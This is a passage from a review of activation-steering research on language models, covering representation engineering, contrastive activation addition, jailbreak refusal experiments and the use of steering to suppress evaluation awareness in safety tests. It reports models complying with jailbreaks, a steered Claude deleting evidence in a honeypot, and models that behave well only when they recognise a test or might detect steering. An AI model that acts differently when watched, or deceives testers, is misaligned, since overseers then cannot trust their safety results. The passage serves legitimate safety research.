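R(M, l, x) is the original model's activation, vᶜ is the contrast vector for this text, and vʳ is an optional reading vector. The strengths α and β set how far the target lies from the original. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the distance between the adapted model's activation and the target, summed over the chosen layers:

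loss = Σₗ ‖m(R(M_adapted, l, x) − target)‖₂

The mask m removes the positions before the response from the loss. In the honesty experiment, α was 5 and β was 0, which left out the reading vector. Training took 40 to 80 steps on ordinary instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. The developer can then merge the adapters into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. Unlike the vector methods, LoRRA is a form of fine-tuning, so it loses steering's advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

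### Three operators

An operator determines how the controller changes an activation R. With the strength left out, Zou and colleagues use three:

- Linear combination: R′ = R ± v
- Piecewise: R′ = R + sign(Rᵀv)v
- Projection: R′ = R − (Rᵀv / ‖v‖²)v

The sign function is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With v = (2, 0, 0), the operators change two example activations as follows:

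| Operator | R = (3, 1, 2) | R = (−1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding v | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Piecewise | (5, 1, 2) | (−3, 1, 2) |
| Projection | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |

Adding or subtracting the direction suits a goal that applies to every input, such as more honesty. It can also reverse what the model had computed, as in the second column, where the first number changes from −1 to 1. The piecewise operator strengthens whichever side the activation is already on, so it suits a judgement that should vary with the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Projection removes the direction from the activation, which makes it useful for testing whether the model needs the information the direction carries.

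### Honesty control on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues then tried to raise the standard TruthfulQA score, which prompting the models to be truthful had not done. They compared their three controllers with a variant of ActAdd, Turner and colleagues' single-pair method. The variant takes the difference between the last tokens of the two prompts, and it worked better here than the original.

| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) | Extra compute in use |
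|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | none |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 | very little |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | very little |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 | over 3 times as much |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 | negligible |

Zou and colleagues report that the contrast vector's gain of 18.1 percentage points on the 13B model was the best published result at the time. A reading vector from many stimuli beat the single-pair method by only 0.4 points on the 7B model and 3.6 on the 13B model. Most of the improvement came from fitting the vector to each input or training the model to imitate such vectors, and much less came from finding a better fixed direction.

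Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, whose statements are correct, from an honest one, whose statements match what it believes. TruthfulQA checks only correctness, so a higher score doesn't show that a model is more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says in reply to neutral questions, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

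On this test, LoRRA raised the honesty of Llama-2-7B by 6.6% and of Llama-2-13B by 13.1%. A short system prompt asking for honest answers did better on the smaller model (12.2%) and worse on the larger one (8.8%). Both models still lied. Andy Zou advised on the LoRRA experiments, so errors in reproducing the method are unlikely to explain these results.

### Refusing harmful requests

Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B. The resulting reading vector distinguished harmful from harmless held-out instructions with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The model therefore complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

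They then tried to make the model act on this information. Adding the harmfulness vector to every input could make harmless requests look harmful, so they also tested the piecewise operator. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of 250 harmless instructions that the model followed, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmful instructions that it refused.

| Control | No jailbreak | Hand-written jailbreak | Automatically generated jailbreak |
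|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Adding the vector | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Piecewise | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Against the automatically generated jailbreak, the piecewise operator raised refusals of harmful requests from 16% to 83% and lowered the share of harmless requests the model followed by 6 percentage points. Without a jailbreak, the model already refused 99% of harmful requests, so there was almost no room for improvement, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 12%. Zou and colleagues write that the model remained as good at following benign instructions, which understates this loss. The piecewise operator's advantage over plain addition is also modest. Without a jailbreak, it led by two percentage points on harmless requests, or about five requests out of 250.

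### Power-seeking and immoral behaviour in games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark places a model in text-based games and scores how much reward it earns, how much power it gains and how immorally it acts, with lower scores being better for power and immorality. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to train models toward or away from power-seeking and immorality, and averaged the scores over 30 games.

| Model and direction of control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
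|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, toward | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, no control | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, toward | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, no control | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training away from these behaviours lowered both scores by 4 to 7% and left the reward about the same or slightly higher. Training toward them made the 7B model clearly more immoral but barely affected the 13B model. All the scores moved in the expected direction, but the changes are small, and the table has no margins of error. The contrast prompts in training were instructions to pretend to play a certain character in a game, so the experiment tested LoRRA in a setting close to its training setting.

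### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues propose four tests of whether a direction represents a concept. A correlation test checks whether the direction, used as a probe, predicts the concept in new examples. A manipulation test checks whether steering up or down along the direction changes the model's behaviour. A termination test removes the direction and measures how much performance drops. A large drop suggests that the direction is necessary. A recovery test removes the concept completely and then restores only the direction. If performance returns, the direction is sufficient.

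They demonstrated the value of this scheme on utility. The stimuli were pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and the model was LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They found a direction in five ways:

- the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate"
- PCA
- K-means, which sorts activations into two clusters without labels and takes the difference between their centres
- the difference between the average activations of labelled good and bad scenarios
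- logistic regression, a classifier trained on the same labels

They tested correlation by classifying new scenarios. They tested manipulation by cutting 250 scenarios off midway, having the model continue each one twice, steered up and then down, and checking whether a sentiment classifier rated the upward version as more positive. They tested termination by projecting the direction out and measuring the loss of accuracy. They report no recovery test for utility.

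Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but steering with it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all, so accuracy alone was a poor basis for choosing a direction for control. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction predicted utility and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. PCA and K-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference between labelled averages did best overall.

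One likely reason is that classifying and steering are different tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction can separate the averages of two groups widely and still classify poorly, if the activations also vary a lot along it within each group. Suppose pleasant and unpleasant scenarios differ on average by 4 in one coordinate and by 1 in another, with variances within each group of 16 and 0.25. If the two coordinates vary independently within each group, the best classifier weights each by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives 0.25 and 4. This direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, so steering along it hardly changes the first, where the groups differ most on average.

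The two directions are sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the directions found by logistic regression and by average differences. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For compassion, it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the two vectors should steer about equally well. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. The lowest figure came from the case in which honest and dishonest activations overlapped most. The utility result is therefore a reason to test a classifier's direction before steering with it, but not to rule such directions out.

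The manipulation test used sentiment as a stand-in for utility, so a vector made from "Love" and "Hate" may score well simply by producing affectionate words.

Zou and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on memorised text. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of more than 100 famous quotations, and it completed 89.3% of them word for word. When they subtracted a vector that distinguishes famous literary openings from invented ones, the share fell to 37.9%. Shuffling the vector's numbers into random order left the share at 87.4%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size. Subtracting the original vector lowered the model's accuracy on the dates of historical events only from 97.2% to 96.2%. However, adding the vector did not increase word-for-word completions, which fell slightly to 84.5%.

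### Emotions, and whether the model tracks its own

For the emotion experiment, GPT-4 wrote over 1,200 short scenarios intended to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. One was "Finding a worm in your apple." In LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the activations for these scenarios gradually separated into six clusters from the early layers to the later layers. Zou and colleagues used LAT to find a reading vector for each emotion and then added the vectors to the model's activations during conversations.

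The model's tone changed to match the emotion. Steering toward happiness also made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests it had refused before, while steering toward sadness did not. Zou and colleagues compare this with findings that people comply more readily when in a good mood. A simpler explanation is that the happiness vector makes an enthusiastic opening more likely, and a reply that begins with enthusiasm tends to continue as agreement. The sadness result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

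Zou and colleagues also conclude from the change in tone that the model can track its "own" emotional responses and use them to write text that fits. The experiment doesn't show this, because if adding a vector makes cheerful words more probable, the text becomes cheerful whether or not the model also represents the change in its state. Zou and colleagues never asked the steered model whether it noticed a change, so they had no answers to compare with those of an unsteered model. The origin of the vectors adds to the doubt, since they were obtained by asking the model to consider the emotion in a scenario rather than to describe its own state.

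In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the question in much more detail in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found vectors for 171 emotion words and confirmed that such vectors influence behaviour. For example, steering the model toward "blissful" while it read about an activity strengthened its preference for that activity, and steering it toward "hostile" weakened that preference.

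But the vectors were not specific to the Assistant, the character the model plays in a conversation. The model used one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. The same directions appeared when Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the human and the Assistant with two generic characters. The vectors also tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. The model can still recover a character's emotions by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation, and the researchers may have missed a representation specific to the Assistant. On their evidence, though, a happiness vector added while the Assistant is writing may represent only that the current speaker is happy, whoever that is.

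## How well steering controls current models, and its use in safety tests

Since 2023, researchers have built steering vectors from larger sets of contrast pairs than Turner, Zou and their colleagues used, and have compared steering with stronger alternatives. They found that steering shifts a model's behaviour on average, but how well it works varies from one input to the next, and a good prompt usually gives better control. AI developers also use steering in safety tests, where they suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and check whether it then behaves worse.

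### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce the noise in any single one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite under the lead author's earlier surname, Rimsky. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. For example, a question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that consents, and the other ends with the letter of the answer that refuses. The experimenter records the residual stream at that letter, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages over all N pairs:

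v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Subtracting within each pair cancels the wording of the question, but the answer letters cancel only when the differences are averaged, and only if each letter marks the behaviour equally often. Suppose the first coordinate encodes consent and the second encodes "A" as opposed to "B". The difference might be (2, 1) for a pair in which "A" is the consenting answer and (2, −1) for one in which "B" is. Their average, (2, 0), contains only the consent component.

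ActAdd adds its vector at the start of the prompt, while CAA adds its vector at every position after the prompt and so acts on each token the model writes. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They told the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that people should eat only dessert. When they added the sycophancy vector at strength 2, the model called this a great idea, and when they subtracted it, the model warned about sugar and calories.

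They measured the probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing each behaviour, averaged over 50 new questions. They compared steering at strength 1 with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
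| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Steering beat the prompt on four behaviours and lost on three, and combining the two had the strongest effect on five. Panickssery and colleagues write that CAA steers every behaviour consistently, but adding the sycophancy vector made this model slightly less sycophantic. The vector worked better on the 7-billion-parameter model's written answers. GPT-4 rated their sycophancy at 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted, all low scores on a scale that goes up to 10.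 At the same strength, the refusal vector had no visible effect on written answers, which were rated between 4.60 and 4.62.

They also report that CAA does little harm to general ability, which they measured on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with each question reduced to two possible answers. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 0.63. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered this to 0.58, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.50, so steering away from sycophancy or hallucination, as a developer would want to do, removed between a third and a half of the model's margin over chance.

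CAA is still in use. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses it to make models more sycophantic in order to test defences against sycophancy without retraining a model. The paper averages over 100 pairs of full written answers instead of single-letter answers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses CAA as the baseline for a newer method designed to make sycophancy rise and fall steadily with the steering strength.

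### Effects that vary and reverse

An average over 50 questions can hide large differences between them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability. If the score difference rises evenly from −3 to 3 as the strength goes from −1.5 to 1.5, the slope is 2. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

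Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the slopes were negative. The average slope can still be well above zero. If 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8.

One cause was which answer letter stood for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, so they should have cancelled out of the vector, but they still affected how the model responded to it. Steering worked better on one set of corrigibility questions when the matching answer was "B", and on a set about whether the model knows it is a language model when it was "A". The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

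The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour or the questions about it than on the model. Vectors also lost some of their effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. They carried over to new prompts best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for control, because people usually steer a model because it doesn't already behave as intended.

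### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Turner and colleagues had compared steering only with weak prompts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much fairer comparison in *AxBench*. They chose 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into answers to unrelated requests. Each method that needed training data could use up to 144 example texts per concept. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

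An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (c), for following the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A 0 on any of the three makes the whole score 0, even for a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the request. Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to pick the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, and the other half to score the methods.

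They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The table gives the probability that the method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
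| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Zou and colleagues' LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |

The difference of averages, the calculation behind CAA, was the best detector in the table but worked poorly for steering. Prompting also gained far more from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the difference of averages stayed between 0.16 and 0.32.

Acting on activations can still work despite the low scores. LoRA fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weights, whereas LoReFT, which came second, trains a small change to its activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single vector per concept and did more than twice as well as the difference of averages. Much of the gap is therefore between trained interventions and vectors obtained by subtraction. Subtraction was also at a disadvantage in this test because GPT-4o-mini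 wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those that didn't, so the difference between them may include GPT-4o-mini's style.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, one of the losing methods. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers have to label the features afterwards, and Wu and colleagues used labels that a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and then steered about as well as LoRA had, but less well than prompting. They kept only features that had passed a check of steering ability, so their result doesn't describe typical features.

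They add that prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. The reason for the advantage hardly matters for most practical purposes, since users have the trained models. It does matter when an instruction can't do the job. For example, a tester can't simply tell a model to forget that it might be in a test, because the instruction itself mentions the test.

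### Side effects and toxicity

Most methods change every number in the residual stream, or in a whole component of a layer, to change one behaviour. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, which is meant to limit the side effects by changing at most 100 individual numbers, compared with about 4,000 for CAA.

To choose these numbers, Feng and colleagues ran a model on pairs of good and bad responses and counted how often each number was higher for the good one. A number that was higher in 90 of 100 pairs gets a score of 0.9. AUSteer then scales the number instead of adding a constant. At a strength of 0.5, it multiplies a number with a score of 0.9 by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.45. If a number is more often lower for good responses, AUSteer shrinks it. Scaling keeps the change in proportion to the input, but it moves negative numbers the wrong way. For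 example, it turns −1 into −1.45 when the aim was to raise it. On Gemma-2-9B, scaling still beat adding a fixed value by 1.9 percentage points in average accuracy on reasoning and arithmetic.

A smaller experiment suggests why changing fewer numbers can help. Llama-2-7B answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering a whole attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part, raised accuracy to 73.7% with the better of two existing methods. Changing just one of that head's 128 numbers raised it to 74.5%, while changing certain others lowered it. Feng and colleagues tried about 32 of the numbers, and picking the best result overstates the gain.

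The AUSteer paper tested detoxification on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the newer Qwen3-8B, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. CAA, a better-known method, scored 84.6, 98.8 and 76.2 respectively, where higher is better. The version of AUSteer that acts on feed-forward parts scored 89.2, 99.3 and 81.7. Unlike Turner and colleagues' table for ActAdd, the table has no toxicity score for the unsteered models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much any of them reduced toxicity. All the methods scored about 99 on Gemma, so those results barely distinguish them.

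The evidence on side effects is also indirect. Feng and colleagues got more correct answers by steering toward them, and less toxic text by steering away from toxicity. People rated that text as slightly better written than a rival method's. In their main experiments, however, they didn't check whether steering a model away from toxicity makes it worse at arithmetic, the kind of damage that changing fewer numbers is supposed to prevent.

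### Character traits, emotions and a short-lived product

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used averaged differences in activations to control character traits. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes a set of questions and system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two resulting sets of answers. Subtracting this vector while a model writes can suppress sycophancy or fabrication, but strong steering also lowers general ability. Chen and colleagues therefore tried adding the vector during fine-tuning on flawed data and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already moved the activations toward the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the finished model kept more of its ability.

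Research on steering emotions has moved from the model's tone to its actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, unlike vectors for negative emotions. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published at release.) This finding fits Zou and colleagues' observation that LLaMA-2 complied more with harmful requests when they steered it toward happiness.

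In June 2026, Anthropic briefly included steering in its plans for a commercial product. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's description of safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models. The safeguards would make the model less effective through changes to the prompt, steering vectors or other methods, without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, and it now visibly sends such requests to an older model. The changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the revision on June 11. Critics objected to the secrecy, so the episode provides little evidence of how well the steering would have worked.

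### Suppressing awareness of a test

Safety testers want to know how a model will behave in real use, but capable models often recognise when they are being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still be unsafe. To study evaluation awareness with steering, testers find a vector that represents being in a test, subtract it, and check whether the model misbehaves.

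Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, describes the method, which used 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrast pairs. One pair contrasted a statement that the Assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a statement that it is having a conversation with a user. Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time at every token position. It adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the text, and used a classifier to remove responses that were still garbled.

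The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could gain from acting badly. Two other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test and how often it took misaligned (harmful or deceptive) actions.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
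|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions, and for most the rate of such actions was 0% or 1–5%. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions, so the size of the change alone does not explain the results. The control is weaker for the four contrast vectors, because Anthropic did not adjust them to that length.

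In one honeypot, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose this. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and did not mention being tested. When the vector for testing was subtracted, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. But the steered model did not reason about whether to delete the files, which was unusual for misaligned responses without steering. Anthropic concedes that steering may just have impaired the model's reasoning.

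The vectors might also carry something besides test awareness, such as a tendency toward ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the contrast pairs nor the feature labels mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out because a model may have learned to associate tests with careful behaviour. An earlier version of the model responded more strongly to the same steering, with more misaligned actions. Anthropic concludes that part, but not all, of the improvement during training came from recognising tests.

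Researchers outside the large companies have run similar experiments on open-weight models, whose activations anyone can change. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B can tell test prompts from real ones, and that the probe classifies current safety tests as tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steers reasoning models toward or away from test awareness to see how safely they act. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never mention a test in scenarios built to tempt them, so reading their answers would not reveal any awareness they had. It also found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness, which is a simpler remedy than steering where it works.

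Anthropic repeated the steering tests on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing awareness of being tested modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on other tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from the system card. One is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. The other is that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do so in real use too. *Evaluation Awareness*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering that model also increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview was less misaligned than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering.

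Models have since become more likely to recognise tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal representations, though the effects on behaviour were modest so far. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) places the analysis of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so Anthropic treats this analysis as a check on whether its other safety results can be trusted.

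### The assumption that the model does not notice

A tester who uses steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested assumes that the steered model acts as it would in real use. This assumption requires that the model not notice the steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025) argues in *Steering Awareness* that testers can't take this for granted, because models can learn to detect steering through fine-tuning.

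Noticing the steering would matter because ordinary users can't change a model's activations, so a model that detects an injected vector has a new reason to conclude that it is in a laboratory, even if the vector has hidden the usual signs. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in situations it takes to be tests. If it notices the steering in half the trials and treats only those as tests, the tester will measure a rate of 5%, half the true rate.

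A tester could also make the opposite error. If a model behaves strangely because steering has disturbed its state, the tester might attribute the behavior to the missing test awareness instead. Random vectors help to check for this, but only if the model detects them as readily as meaningful ones.

Counting how often the model mentions a test doesn't show whether it still knows it is in one, because the steering suppresses those mentions. Mowshowitz notes that in Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, steering reduced spoken awareness of being tested but in some conditions did little to reduce unspoken awareness. If models do notice steering, this weakens the reassuring results most. A misaligned action under steering still shows that the model can be pushed into it, but a 0% rate of such actions, as in the financial crime test, could mean either that the model is safe or that it still knew it was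 in a test.

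## What changes when a steered model is asked about itself

One way to test whether a model notices steering is to steer it and ask. The vector also makes the model more likely to say the injected word, so a mention of that word may be a direct effect of the vector rather than evidence that the model noticed it. When the aim is to control the model's output, the same mention counts as success. The two kinds of experiment therefore need different scoring and different control conditions, even though they use the same intervention.

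| | Steering for control | Steering to test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Add a vector to the residual stream | Add a vector to the residual stream |
| Prompt | Any ordinary request | A question about the model's own state |
| Outcome to measure | Topic, tone or behaviour | Whether the answer about the state is correct |
| Success | The output changes as intended and stays coherent | The model reports the injections that happened and no others |
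| Mention of the concept | Success | Possible contamination |
| Main controls | Unsteered outputs, random vectors, a good prompt, tests for side effects | Trials without an injection, random vectors, unrelated yes-or-no questions |

Random vectors serve different purposes in control experiments and awareness tests. In a control experiment, they show how much change any disturbance the size of the steering vector would cause. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared each steering vector with eight random ones and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average. In an awareness test, a model that reports an injection is right even if the vector is random. But a random vector stands for no known concept, so the researcher can score whether the model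 detects the injection but not whether it identifies the concept.

### True and false positives

Suppose researchers run 100 trials with an injection and 100 clean trials without one, and ask two models each time whether they detect an injected thought. The results of this invented experiment are:

| | "Yes" on injected trials | "Yes" on clean trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20 points |
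| Model B | 42 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0 points |

Model A answered "yes" only on injected trials. Model B answered "yes" on injected trials twice as often as A, but it answered "yes" just as often on trials without an injection, so its answers carry no information about whether there was one. The chance that a trial had an injection is 50% before B answers and still 50% after B answers "yes".

A "no" from model A is much less informative. The model said "no" 180 times, and 80 of those answers (44%) came from injected trials, so a safety tester who asks such a model whether it noticed the steering learns little from a denial. Having no false positives in 100 clean trials also doesn't prove that the false positive rate is zero, because a model with a true rate of 3% would get the same result about 5% of the time.

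Clean trials also don't rule out the possibility that the vector makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, which would give model A the same scores even if it noticed nothing. To test this, Lindsey injected his vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Naming the concept should be scored separately from detecting the injection, because once the model has said "yes", the vector makes the right word more likely. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept. A model that first writes "love" and then reports an injection may have inferred the injection from its own answer.

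### What counts as introspection

Introspection usually means knowing one's own mental states directly. People know they are hungry, for example, without having to observe their own behaviour (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). Researchers disagree about what would count as introspection in a language model.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model describes its state correctly. A model that claims to know something it doesn't know fails.
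- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so fails.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. A steered model that realises after a few sentences that it keeps bringing up love fails.
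- Metacognitive representation: the model internally represents something about its state, such as that a thought is out of place, before or while it reports it.

To explain why he requires metacognitive representation, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while steering it toward the word "love". The model may naturally begin with "I am thinking about" and then pick "love" because the vector favours that word. The answer is accurate and depends on the injected state, without that influence passing through earlier text. But the model had not represented anything about its own state until it completed the sentence.

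A researcher can make this shortcut harder by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, since a push toward "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards a correct answer as only indirect evidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even reliable detection could come from a simple reaction to an unusual state.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a different definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They reject an answer in which Google's Gemini explained how it had written a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it cannot do. They accept some reports about sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each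 token. In their example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants, judged how creative it was, and correctly concluded whether its temperature was high or low. This report meets the causal condition because the temperature affected the sentence, which Gemini then used to judge the temperature.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone else could have read the same sentence. They compare Gemini to a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and concludes that they have a fever. Their definition requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could apply using the same or less computation.

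They also tested how well four GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. A model judged its own temperature no more accurately than another model did.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data and question, does not report. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers without writing the answers first, for example whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number. GPT-4o was trained on the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the Llama model still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately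 than GPT-4o did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage may come from other differences between the two models.

The definitions differ on four kinds of report. Some of the judgments below are the researchers' own, and the others follow from the wording of their definitions.

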